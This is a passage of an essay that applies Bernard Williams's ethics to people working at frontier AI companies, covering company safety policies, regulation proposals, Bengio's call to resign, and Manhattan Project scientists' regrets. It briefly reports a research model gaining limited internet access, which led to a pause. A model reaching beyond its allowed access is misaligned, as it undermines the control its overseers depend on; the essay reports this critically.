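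Anthropic also argued that if it fell behind less careful rivals, it would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument defends a disagreeable act as necessary to keep a worthwhile project going, a kind of reason Bernard Williams found insidious. It may still be correct. But it could justify dropping almost any burdensome promise while a rival is close behind, so a company that relies on it should say what it would refuse to do even if every rival did it. Anthropic has partly done so by promising to keep its current protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. Sophie Williams and Freund call its unconditional commitments "relatively modest". The company can also amend them by itself, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July.

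OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains such models without live internet access. A sympathetic observer could say that OpenAI gave up eleven days in a close race and changed its procedures before resuming. A sceptic could answer that the company had just had an accident it could hardly ignore, and that it decided for itself when to start again.

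Both readings fit the facts. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind hold that no company can slow down without regulation. The pause is some evidence against that view. But it does not show that OpenAI would stop before an accident, or for long enough to lose its place to a rival, which are the cases the reluctance criterion is mostly about.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026 and proposed legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposals partly address criticism from Sophie Williams and Freund, who had said in March that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation.

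Opponents accuse Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets rules written to suit itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase about the November plan. He had already objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for the largest companies, but that it would eventually apply to much smaller ones. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

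Some people who want regulation share this worry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks President Trump was foolish to say that no regulation was needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

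A company loses less by asking for a rule that binds everyone than by stopping alone, and a company in the lead may gain if the race slows down. But a waiting period would presumably bind the leading company first, since it would be the first to have a much stronger model. The cost of testing and paperwork, by contrast, would burden small companies more. Amodei's support for the waiting period is therefore better evidence of reluctance than his support for the paperwork. If he accepted a waiting period that somebody else had written and that Anthropic disliked, that would be better evidence still.

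### Whom do the companies select?

Bernard Williams thought it more useful to approach this problem by asking which features of a political system attract and promote people who don't mind disagreeable acts. He discussed publicity, relations among politicians, recruitment and promotion. He did not think the public could solve the problem by examining each politician's conscience.

Bernard Williams thought that publicity, which is often assumed to keep leaders honest, could also make them hypocrites who compete to put out the first press release. Anthropic's risk reports give the public more information than it had before. But as Sophie Williams and Freund point out, the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out, and it is required to have the reports independently reviewed only in rare circumstances. Publicity works best when leaders have less to lose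 from an honest admission than from concealment. Under the old policy, a frank report that a model was dangerous could have halted the company's main business.

Colleagues affect which courses of action are "even discussible", as Williams put it. He thought a close-knit group could be better or worse than the people outside it. Judith hopes her company is holding out against more ruthless rivals. But if its staff mostly talk to one another, they may stop hearing objections that would be obvious to a teacher in Leeds. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its policy, and many of its staff can read the full risk reports. Both make it easier to object, but neither ensures that anyone will listen.

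Someone who finds the danger of AI intolerable will not apply to an AI company, and an employee who comes to find it intolerable may leave. Those who remain include Judith, who dislikes the danger but thinks her work is worth it, and Tom, who has hardly thought about the danger. An interviewer may struggle to tell Judith from a candidate who has learned to sound like her. Williams also observed that political systems without an orderly way of replacing leaders tend to select ruthless ones. If the directors can remove Helen only by a boardroom coup, her successor will probably be someone skilled at internal power struggles.

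Promotion may matter most. Williams thought that reaching the top usually takes a kind of ambition that does not always go with good judgment. He therefore wanted people without that ambition to have honourable careers just below the top. He thought this was harder when a few personalities dominated a government. He mentioned the British politician R. A. Butler, whose career some people called a failure even though he held almost every major office except prime minister.

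Tom's work produces results that everyone can see, such as a 30% cut in the cost of running a model, but when Judith's work succeeds, nothing happens. If Helen rewards visible results, Tom will be promoted faster, and in ten years he may be the one deciding which models to release. Helen could give the head of safety the same pay and standing as the head of products. She could also promote a researcher who had good reasons for delaying a release, even though it turned out to be harmless.

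## Refusing to take part, and the charge of moral self-indulgence

Martin used to work with Judith at the nonprofit, and her company offered him the same job. He refused because he did not want any part in building something that might kill everyone. The company hired Colin instead, a capable engineer who thinks the danger is exaggerated. If Martin would have caught more deceptive models than Colin will, a critic might say that he put keeping his own hands clean ahead of protecting everybody he could have protected.

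In 1975 the British philosopher Jonathan Glover called this kind of fault "a possessive attitude" towards one's own virtue. Someone with this attitude wants to keep a good opinion of himself. A critic might instead call Martin squeamish, meaning that he wants to avoid an unpleasant feeling, like someone who fails to help after a road accident because he can't stand the sight of blood. Either way, the critic thinks Martin put himself ahead of the people at risk.

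Bernard Williams named and examined this charge in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1981). He had already written sympathetically about people who refuse, such as George, a chemist who does not want a job developing chemical and biological weapons even though a keener chemist will take it if he declines.

### Caring about being good

People who object to a detestable act often argue that it would not work anyway. They may say, for example, that giving in to hijackers is pointless because they can't be trusted to keep their promises. Williams thought this was sometimes true but called it "a cop-out" as a general answer. He therefore considered a case in which refusing will almost certainly lead to something worse. In one of his examples, a man is invited to kill someone, and if he refuses, somebody else will kill that person and several others.

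Martin's choice was much less clear. Williams accepted that the more horrible an act is, the more probable its good result has to be, and Martin may have thought the job would do more harm than good. But if he agreed with Judith's estimates and refused anyway, was he being self-indulgent?

Williams argues that Martin is not self-indulgent merely because he knowingly chose the worse result for moral reasons. If that were all the word meant, the critic would only be repeating that utilitarianism is true. The word has to describe a fault that other people would recognise too. Williams imagines a man who bravely does what he takes to be his duty and dies in a project that utilitarians would reject. The man may have been rash or foolish, but nobody would call him self-indulgent, partly because he lost his own life.

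A utilitarian can also be self-indulgent. Suppose a doctor abandons her sick father, who depends on her, to work for a charity that helps far more people. She may have chosen the better result. But if she does not seem to care much about any of those people, we may suspect that her main concern is to be a caring person.

Williams thought the critic's charge of moral self-indulgence was aimed at people who act from a wish to see themselves as virtuous. A self-indulgent man wants to see himself as generous, rather than wanting other people to have what they need. The same can happen with loyalty or love. A man may do something reckless because he loves Isolde, or because he likes to think of himself as a great Tristan.

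Williams objected to the man who thinks less about what is needed than about expressing his own generosity, and who enjoys the thought of having expressed it. He saw nothing self-indulgent in a man who asks himself what a generous person would do and then does it. The self-indulgent man's motive will sooner or later affect what he does. If his neighbour can't pay her rent, he may buy her a present she will remember him by instead of helping her pay it.

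### "Not through me"

Martin might say that even if other people build the technology, it will not be through him. Glover called this thought the Solzhenitsyn principle, after a passage in the novelist's Nobel lecture. The thought sounds self-indulgent because it is about Martin. Williams agreed that it was about oneself but denied that it was a motive. Anyone who says it must have some other reason for refusing, and we have to judge that reason.

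If Martin refuses because he is afraid that the work will contaminate him, his critics may fairly call him a coward. If he refuses only because he resents other people giving him reasons to do it, Williams would think his motive too arbitrary when innocent people have so much at stake. But if he refuses because he thinks it is wrong to gamble with strangers' lives, he is thinking about the strangers, and "not through me" only means that he won't let anyone else's behaviour push him into doing the work.

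Williams similarly said that if integrity were a motive, a person acting from it would have nothing to think about except himself and his character. He admired integrity but did not think it was a virtue. Generosity gives people a motive, and courage helps them act on the motives they have, but integrity does neither. People have integrity when they act on the motives that are most deeply their own, and have the virtues that let them do so. Parents can therefore teach it only indirectly, by bringing up a child to care about something and to have the strength of character to live accordingly.

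So if Martin says he refused in order to protect his integrity, he has either misdescribed his reason or given a bad one. He would do better to talk about the people at risk.

A utilitarian could accept that Martin had good motives and still think he made the wrong choice, since his motives did not make anyone safer. Williams replies that even utilitarians want most people to hate endangering others, and that people who do will sometimes refuse even when the expected benefits of going ahead outweigh the risks. If we are glad that Martin is like this, Williams asks, what do we add by saying that he did the wrong thing? Martin deliberated as such a person does, so we do not mean that he should have deliberated better, and we do not want parents to raise their children to be different.

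But we may be able to keep a good disposition and still teach people when to overrule it. A fire service wants officers who hate to leave anyone behind, but it also trains them to get out of a building that is about to collapse. Williams conceded that feelings about promises and honesty can adapt in this way up to a point. He doubted that many other worthwhile dispositions could, but he gave little evidence for this psychological claim.

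Williams thought squeamishness was a weakness that often came from confusion or a lack of self-knowledge, but he did not want to cure it by teaching people to discount their moral feelings. Theorists who favour that cure like to cite a lapsed Catholic who feels guilty about missing Mass. The lapsed Catholic wants to get rid of the guilt entirely, but neither Martin nor his critics want him to stop minding about danger to strangers. His critics can still ask whether the danger is really what disgusts him. If what disgusts him is the slogans on the office walls, he has a poor reason to turn down useful work.

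### Refusers and tragic heroes

Judith could be self-indulgent too. Suppose she tells her friends that she has given up her peace of mind so that they can keep theirs. She may really be losing sleep, but she may also have taken the job because she likes to see herself as a tragic hero who does what more delicate people won't. Walzer suspected Weber's suffering servant of something similar, and John von Neumann, who worked on the atomic bomb, thought that people sometimes confess guilt to claim credit for the sin.

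Other people join because they like to think of themselves as the good side in a race. Buterin warns in *Contra Scott on SURA* that both sides in a conflict often have good reason to think they are right. Someone who imposes his own idea of justice on everyone else can then be hard to tell from someone who is merely selfish. This complaint differs from Williams's because it does not depend on vanity. Helen could care only about other people's safety and still override what they want.

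We can test Martin's motives by offering him a chance to do something useful that would spoil his image. Suppose Colin asks him for private advice on testing models, and nobody will give him credit for it. If Martin cares about the people at risk, he should at least be tempted. He might still have a good reason to say no, such as fearing that his advice would mainly help the company sell its models. But if he refuses only because he wants to be able to say that he never helped the company, he cares too much about his record.

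The test might go badly for Judith. If she learns that her tests don't work, she should want to improve them or leave. If she avoids finding out, she may care more about being everyone's protector than about whether anyone is protected. She may also just want to keep her salary, which would be ordinary self-interest.

It also helps to ask what each of them has given up. Martin turned down an extra $560,000 a year, which counts in his favour. But Williams thought that people could make a sacrifice and still admire their own virtue, even if the sacrifice left less scope for it. Judith's sleepless nights are a loss too, though her friends have only her word for them.

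Her friends could also listen to how she explains herself. Williams pointed out that generous people are more likely to think "I want to help" than to reason from the premise that they are generous. If Judith talks mostly about the kind of person she is, her friends have only a little reason to be suspicious, because people who have to defend their choices naturally talk about themselves.

Williams warned that it is not at all easy to tell which motive is at work, in other people or in oneself. He also suggested that thinking about one's own courage might make a person braver, but that thinking about some other virtues in oneself tends to destroy the motive behind them. Judith will probably learn more by checking whether her tests work than by asking herself whether she is a good person.

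### Bengio's letter

In a letter published on 8 October 2026, Bengio called on safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies. He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He began by saying that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He had told himself that the danger was remote and that other people would fix it in time. When ChatGPT came out, he could no longer believe this, and he now wonders whether the world would be better off if he had listened earlier.

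Bengio's confession supports his argument, even if a suspicious reader might think that he feels guilty and wants other people to join in his penance. If a leading scientist could believe whatever let him carry on with work he loved, so can his former students, and they should be wary of their own reasons for staying.

Most of his reasons concern effects. He doubts that safety work inside the companies slows the race enough, and he does not expect governments to regulate in time. He also rejects the argument that the right country or company must build AI first, because he thinks none of them is prepared to build it safely.

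Bengio also offers people somewhere else to work. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that will not scheme against people, and he writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. Fortune (2026) reported in January that LawZero's core model would have no agenda and would only make honest predictions, which could help people oversee other AI systems. Bengio is therefore not asking researchers to avoid advanced AI altogether, whereas someone who cared only about clean hands might refuse to work at LawZero too.

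In the letter, Bengio appeals to more than effects when he asks staff whether they want to be "part of an effort" that may be pushing humanity towards disaster. This is close to "not through me", but Williams would not have called it self-indulgent, because the reason Bengio gives is the danger to humanity. Bengio also writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, this would forbid Judith's work even if she is right that it makes everyone safer. It might forbid LawZero's as well, unless Bengio is sure that its AI could never contribute to a catastrophe.

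Some appeals to conscience are open to the charge of self-indulgence. The forum post *Do you work at an AI lab?* urges staff to quit, warning that their conscience will not forgive them and that they will die full of sorrow. Someone who resigned for that reason would be looking after his own peace of mind, and he could feel better after leaving even if everyone else was in as much danger as before.

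Bengio's appeal is less vulnerable to the charge of self-indulgence, but it depends on what happens when people leave. Even if safety teams are not slowing the race enough, the companies might be more dangerous without them.

### The case for staying

Many of the safety researchers Benton knows at AI companies feel that their companies are trapped in a race. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their places, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

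Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, gives alignment researchers at AI companies a reason to stay. He imagines that attempts to agree on a worldwide pause have failed, and that the companies most concerned about alignment are two or six months ahead of the rest. These companies could stop just before building superintelligence and spend those months using their most advanced models for alignment research. The results would depend on how good their alignment teams were, so Alexander does not want the best people to have left by then.

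Mowshowitz lists four beliefs that Alexander thinks could support telling people to quit. Three are about effects: that alignment will probably fail in a race, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help bring about a pause. The fourth is that racing to superintelligence is evil in itself. Someone who refuses to take part for this last reason may be mistaken, but they need not be thinking about their own purity, just as someone who refuses to torture a prisoner need not be.

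Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that if Martin refuses the job, it will go to Colin, who is equally talented but doesn't care about extinction. Colin will work on whatever gets the current model released, while Martin might have studied problems that will matter for much more powerful models. Halberstadt also thinks that employees have more influence than outsiders, and that resigning over a particular danger makes more of an impression than never applying. Halberstadt recommends that people who join announce beforehand what would make them resign, so that their friends can hold them to it.

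A reader replied that if Colin is just as good, Martin is free to work somewhere that needs people who care about extinction, such as the independent nonprofit evaluator METR. Suppose Martin would prevent 60,000 expected deaths at the company, after subtracting any he caused, and Colin will prevent 35,000. Martin's refusal then means 25,000 more expected deaths at the company. If his work at METR prevents 40,000 that nobody else there would have prevented, he was right to refuse even by utilitarian standards.

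Halberstadt largely accepts this, and advises people who already have a more useful safety job to keep it. The advice to join is for people who would otherwise do something like ordinary software engineering. Judith left a nonprofit job similar to her work at the company, so the advice gives her little support unless the company gives her information or influence that she could not get at the nonprofit. Halberstadt also admits having no clear-cut answer to the objection that the same argument would justify jobs like Tom's.

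Some people who stay use their position to object. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a July letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. But Halberstadt's critic thinks that most people on alignment teams do not speak up forcefully. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, describing colleagues who had accepted the race and concentrated on making their own work as safe as they could. If Judith does this and stops asking what the company does with her work, she too may be keeping her hands clean at other people's expense.

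## What the Manhattan Project scientists felt and did

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, for much the same reason as Judith, because they thought somebody more dangerous might build it first. Judith won't be alive to look back if AI kills everyone, but these scientists lived to read about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and some of them talked about it for decades. Their letters, lectures and interviews are therefore a good test of the ideas of guilt, agent-regret and moral remainder, although several of their most famous sayings are known only second-hand.

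General Leslie Groves ran the project for the army. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bombs. Most of the organised objections before Hiroshima came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, whose scientists had worked out how to make plutonium.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, thought of the atomic bomb in February 1939 and tried to forget about it. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he explained that he changed his mind when Germany overran Poland. He reasoned that if Hitler might get a bomb, the only defence was to have one too and threaten retaliation. This argument enabled him "to still my conscience". He reached Los Alamos early in 1944 and saw from the size of the American effort that Germany could hardly match it. He stayed, unhappily,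 in case the Germans found a short cut. Late that year he learned that they had given up, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Nobody else left the project. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, Rotblat recalled that colleagues most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason for staying. They wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they argued about using it. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed that the people with these reasons were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide. But security officers had forbidden him to discuss his reasons once he decided to go, so he was relying on earlier conversations and on much later ones.

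Rotblat's account of why he left the project is probably too simple. He wrote that in March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Nobody else reported the remark, and Rotblat told a correspondent of The New York Review of Books that it had shocked him but had not made him leave. His biographer Andrew Brown argues that he was partly pushed out. Wellerstein (2012) reports in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* that Brown traces this to a diplomatic row over French scientists, which gave the head of the British team a reason to remove anyone who was not British. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship, and his wife was trapped in Poland. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's version but "no less noble". Rotblat himself had admitted leaving out personal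 matters of some importance.

Even the simple version does not show that he felt guilty about joining. He thought he had joined for a good reason that later stopped applying, and he stood out because he noticed when that happened. Forty years later he still could not guarantee that he would act differently in the same situation.

He might have noticed sooner if the British had been more open. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) reports that British atomic scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany was not going to get a bomb, and that they seem to have made no great effort to alert the Americans. The Americans did not accept what the British did tell them. This history is awkward for people who justify their work by pointing to a rival, because their justification can depend on information that others hold and that their own side has little reason to seek out.

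### The Chicago scientists object

On 11 June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, a committee of seven scientists at Chicago, chaired by James Franck, sent the government a report on the bomb's political consequences. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that scientists could once disclaim direct responsibility for how people used their discoveries, but no longer could, because the danger was so much greater. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that if the United States used the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would not trust the country to help abolish such weapons.

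They also explained why people who had hurried to build a weapon were reluctant to use it. They said they had hurried because they feared Germany, and in their view that was not necessarily a reason to drop the bomb on Japan.

Leo Szilard, a member of the committee, had drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that atomic bombs were possible. In July 1945 he organised a petition to President Truman. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July and carries 70 signatures, including his own. The signatories asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, reports that Groves had the petition classified and made sure that Truman did not see it.

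By then Szilard did not expect to prevent the bombing, but he wanted scientists to go on record against it on moral grounds. The petitioners were worried about other people, which counts against calling their protest moral self-indulgence. They warned that a country that set this precedent might open the door to "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". Signing also carried some risk. Two later government lists marked each signatory as "Important" or "Not Important", often with the date when the person's job ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that officials probably drew up the lists to retaliate.

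At about the same time, Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, asked Chicago scientists how the government should use the bomb, and 150 of them voted. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these results:

| Choice | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring about a prompt surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
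| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People have read these figures in opposite ways. The first three choices all allowed full use in the end, and 87% of the voters picked one of them. But 85% picked something other than the first choice, which came closest to what the government did. The most popular option was also vague, because a "military demonstration in Japan" might mean a harmless explosion over a bay or an attack on a naval base. The date of the poll is uncertain too. Daniels gave it as Thursday, 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday.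 Ptak (2008) dates the request for the poll to before the first test on 16 July, so some voters may not have known that the bomb worked.

The government also had advice in favour of using the bomb. In June its scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and, in a passage that Ptak quotes, saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Oppenheimer had therefore helped build the bomb and also advised using it.

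### What Oppenheimer said, and what others said he said

Oppenheimer made his best-known remark on guilt in a 1947 lecture, published the next year as *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948). He said that physicists felt "a peculiarly intimate responsibility" for having suggested, supported and largely achieved atomic weapons, and that the weapons, "as they were in fact used", had shown how inhuman modern war was. In "some sort of crude sense", he concluded, "the physicists have known sin; and this is a knowledge which they cannot lose."

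Time's *Expiation* (1948) treated Oppenheimer's remark about physicists' sin as a frank admission of guilt. But he was speaking of physicists in general, and he mentioned both making the bomb and using it without saying which was the sin. Later in the lecture he was cool about calls for scientists to take responsibility for the results of their work. He thought these calls did hardly anything except tell scholars to feel "properly uncomfortable", and that at worst they gave scientists an excuse to meddle in matters they did not understand. If he thought he owed something to the people of Hiroshima, he might have been expected to say more about it.

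"I am become death, the destroyer of worlds" is weaker evidence. Oppenheimer later said that this line from the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, came to mind when he saw the light of the first test, but we have only his word for it. He told Cahn (1960, *J. Robert Oppenheimer*) that in the passage a god is persuading a prince who does not want to fight that he must do his duty. The line therefore suggests awe and obligation at least as much as guilt. Oppenheimer also told Cahn that he went for a walk after the test, found a turtle on its back, probably knocked over by the blast, and turned it the right way up because "we had done enough harm for one night". The tape of the interview is missing, but the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026) describes the transcript as nearly verbatim.

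Oppenheimer is said to have told Truman, when they met on 25 October 1945, that he had blood on his hands. The story comes mainly from people who disliked the remark. Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023) compares the surviving versions. The earliest is a May 1946 memo in which Truman complained of a "cry baby" scientist who had wrung his hands and told him they had blood on them. That December, David Lilienthal, head of the new Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his journal that Truman claimed to have replied that the blood was on Truman's hands.

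Most other details of Oppenheimer's meeting with Truman are hearsay. Dean Acheson, later Truman's secretary of state, told a newspaper in 1969 that he had taken Oppenheimer to the meeting, but Truman's appointment calendar does not list him. The story that Truman offered Oppenheimer a handkerchief appears only in later accounts, one of them by Ralph Lapp, a Chicago physicist who had signed Szilard's petition but was not at the meeting. A coarser version of Truman's insult, popular online, is Acheson's wording translated into French and back into English.

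Accounts of what Oppenheimer said differ, and the difference affects how we should classify his feeling. One biographer, who had interviewed him, quotes him as saying "we have blood on our hands". In Lapp's version, Oppenheimer only says that some scientists felt that way. He was probably confessing guilt if he said "I", but he may have been making a political point if he was describing his colleagues. Truman seems to have thought that only one of them could be responsible, but Truman could be responsible for ordering the attack and Oppenheimer for helping to make it possible and advising in favour of it.

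Oppenheimer refused to say that he regretted building the bomb. At a press conference in Tokyo in September 1960, a reporter asked how he felt about coming to Japan. According to Japan Today's *J. Robert Oppenheimer, father of the atomic bomb, visits post-war Japan*, he replied that the visit had not changed his "sense of anguish" about his part in "this whole piece of history", or fully made him regret his responsibility for the technical success. "It isn't that I don't feel bad," he added. "It is that I don't feel worse tonight than last night."

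Oppenheimer was more critical of how the government used the bomb. He told Cahn that if he had known in 1945 what he later learned about the Japanese government, he would have pressed for a much more explicit warning and tried to get peace without the bomb, and added that the choice "never was our decision, anyway". In a 1965 interview recounted in CBS News' *Watch Oppenheimer discuss use of the atomic bomb in 1965 interview*, he was still not confident that there had been a better course. He said that people who play a meaningful part in over 100,000 deaths do not think of them with ease. He believed the scientists had had "a great cause", but did not think their consciences should be entirely easy.

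Agent-regret explains part of Oppenheimer's reaction, because he kept returning to his role in the deaths without wishing he had refused the job. But the lorry driver killed a child by accident, whereas Oppenheimer had recommended using the bomb. Tragic-remorse would fit better if he believed both that the bombing was justified and that it wronged the people it killed, but he never clearly said either in public.

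He may have said more in private. Jiji Press' *Oppenheimer Apologized to Hibakusha A-Bomb Survivors* describes a 2015 video in which his interpreter recalled a 1964 meeting with two survivors. She said he wept and apologised profusely as soon as he saw them. That would be the strongest evidence that he felt remorse towards particular victims, but it depends on one woman's memory fifty-one years later.

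### Staying after Germany's defeat

Robert Wilson, who led the cyclotron group at Los Alamos and then the laboratory's research division, had a narrower regret, which was that he kept working after Germany was defeated. In the 1981 documentary *The Day After Trinity*, he said he would like to think that he could have stopped at that point, taken stock, and walked away, and that he could not understand why he had not. He felt as though somebody had programmed him and his colleagues to do one thing.

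Wilson had thought about the ethics of the bomb before then. He recalled calling a meeting at Los Alamos on what the bomb would do to civilisation, though Oppenheimer had discouraged it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview* also describes Oppenheimer's unwillingness to discuss the bomb's morality with him. Yet Wilson kept working. Richard Feynman recalled that Wilson sat moping after the first test while others celebrated, and said, "It's a terrible thing that we made." Feynman answered that Wilson had got them into it. Feynman was a friend recalling the exchange about thirty years later, but his account agrees with what Wilson said himself.

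Feynman, then a young physicist, remembered enjoying the celebrations. In a BBC interview broadcast in 1981, he said he had joined the project because of the German danger. He called it immoral that, when Germany was defeated, he had not thought to ask why he was still working on the bomb. He also felt dread, as distinct from guilt, after the war. He recalled sitting in New York, working out how much of the city a bomb would destroy, and thinking it pointless for people to build bridges.

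Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian-born theorist, wrote in his 1991 memoir that he had often been disappointed that he never even thought of quitting. He was no longer sure that he had joined only out of fear of the Nazis, since he had also wanted to take part in what his friends were doing.

Wilson, Feynman and Weisskopf all felt something close to guilt about failing to reconsider whether to stay. They blamed themselves for not noticing that there was anything to decide, whereas Walzer's politician knows exactly which rule he is breaking. They could be right to blame themselves even if a person who had reconsidered would have stayed, for example to shorten the war with Japan. If Judith keeps working for a reason that is no longer true, she will not have dirty hands in Walzer's sense, because her work may no longer be right on balance.

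### People who did not regret it

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, is one of the clearest examples of guilt, though over the hydrogen bomb rather than Hiroshima. He continued to think that the wartime work had been necessary. He at first opposed the hydrogen bomb and then helped to develop it, and in 1954 he told the government board reviewing Oppenheimer's security clearance that he still had the feeling he had done the wrong thing.

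In July 1945, Szilard asked Edward Teller, the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, to sign an early version of the petition. Teller, who is usually counted among the unrepentant, replied that he had no hope of clearing his conscience. He wrote that the work was so terrible that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls". He declined to help because he did not think that having built the bomb entitled scientists to decide how to use it. He regretted the bomb's use but not its invention, and wrote in 1962 that it had been a mistake to drop it without a bloodless demonstration first.

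Harold Agnew, who flew on the Hiroshima mission as a scientific observer and later directed Los Alamos, had no such doubts. The San Diego Reader's *Scientists look back on the bomb 40 years later* records that many of his school friends had already died in the war. When survivors asked him for an apology at a televised meeting in 2005, he refused and reminded them of Pearl Harbor. That is a poor answer to someone who was a child in Hiroshima and had no part in that attack, even if the bombing shortened the war.

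According to his friend Stanislaw Ulam, the mathematician John von Neumann used to say, "Some people profess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Ulam's memoir appeared nineteen years after von Neumann died, so this too is hearsay, and other writers word the line slightly differently. In Contingent Magazine's view, Truman resented Oppenheimer's remark for a similar reason, because he wanted the credit for the bombing himself. Von Neumann's suspicion is reasonable when a famous man describes himself as a destroyer of worlds. It is much less plausible about Feynman and Weisskopf, who confessed that they had not been thinking, since such a confession brings little credit.

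### Lobbying, medicine and refusing to work

Within weeks of Hiroshima, Wilson helped to organise the Association of Los Alamos Scientists, which called for international control of atomic energy. It and similar groups at other sites formed a federation, which lobbied Congress against a bill that would have left the armed forces with great influence over atomic research. The scientists won a victory when the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control to a civilian commission instead, although the commission continued to build bombs.

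According to the Atomic Photographers Guild's *Robert Julius Oppenheimer*, Oppenheimer guided the small panel whose plan became the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). Under the plan, an international agency would have taken over the dangerous activities and left the rest to individual countries. The United States put a revised version to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected it, and the arms race that Franck's committee had predicted went ahead.

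Others changed their own work. Wilson refused any further work that required a security clearance, according to Hiroshima & Nagasaki Remembered's *Robert Wilson (1914-2000)*. Rotblat moved into medical physics, studying the effects of radiation on living tissue, and spent the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons. He helped to found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. Rotblat changed course more slowly than he implied. Wellerstein reports Brown's finding that for several years after the war Rotblat taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on the British atomic programme.

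Bethe was the last of these scientists to call on others to refuse weapons work. In 1995, aged eighty-nine, he wrote an open letter for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima. He described his relief that nobody had used nuclear weapons again and his horror at how many had been built. He asked scientists everywhere to "cease and desist" from developing or making more of them, and argued that individual scientists could influence governments by withholding their skills. He did not say that he should have refused to work at Los Alamos.

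This activity does not prove that the scientists felt guilty. Franck's committee thought it had a duty to speak because its members knew of a danger that others did not. Someone who had only read their research would have had much the same duty. Rotblat campaigned for fifty years although he thought he had been right to join. Teller told Szilard that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, but he went on designing weapons.

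### Whose feelings we know about

More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, and most of them did not know what they were making. The scientists discussed in this section are nearly all physicists from Los Alamos or Chicago, and several won Nobel Prizes. Mildred Ginsberg, a "computer" who did calculations, and Marietta Moore, a technician, also signed Szilard's petition, but interviewers did not regularly ask them about their consciences. *Rethinking the beginning of the ‘nuclear age’ through telling feminist nuclear stories* points out that popular accounts of the bomb usually concentrate on a lone male scientist. Readers of such accounts can easily mistake Oppenheimer's feelings for those of everyone on the project.

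These accounts also rely on old memories. Rotblat, Wilson, Feynman and Weisskopf were recalling 1944 and 1945 between about 1980 and the late 1990s, after decades of an arms race. They may have come to regret staying only long afterwards, or made their reasons for joining sound purer than they were. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that some of his archived papers are inconsistent with what he published. The documents from 1945 are more reliable, but they concern what the government should do next and contain little about guilt. Of these, only the poll counts the views of ordinary scientists, and Daniels did not ask whether they were sorry.

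### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Manhattan Project scientists worked during a war that had already killed tens of millions of people. They could reasonably think that more people would die with every week of delay, and the deaths of Agnew's school friends gave him a reason to hurry. AI companies often say that they too are in a race, but nobody is bombing their cities, so Judith can take six months to decide whether to stay.

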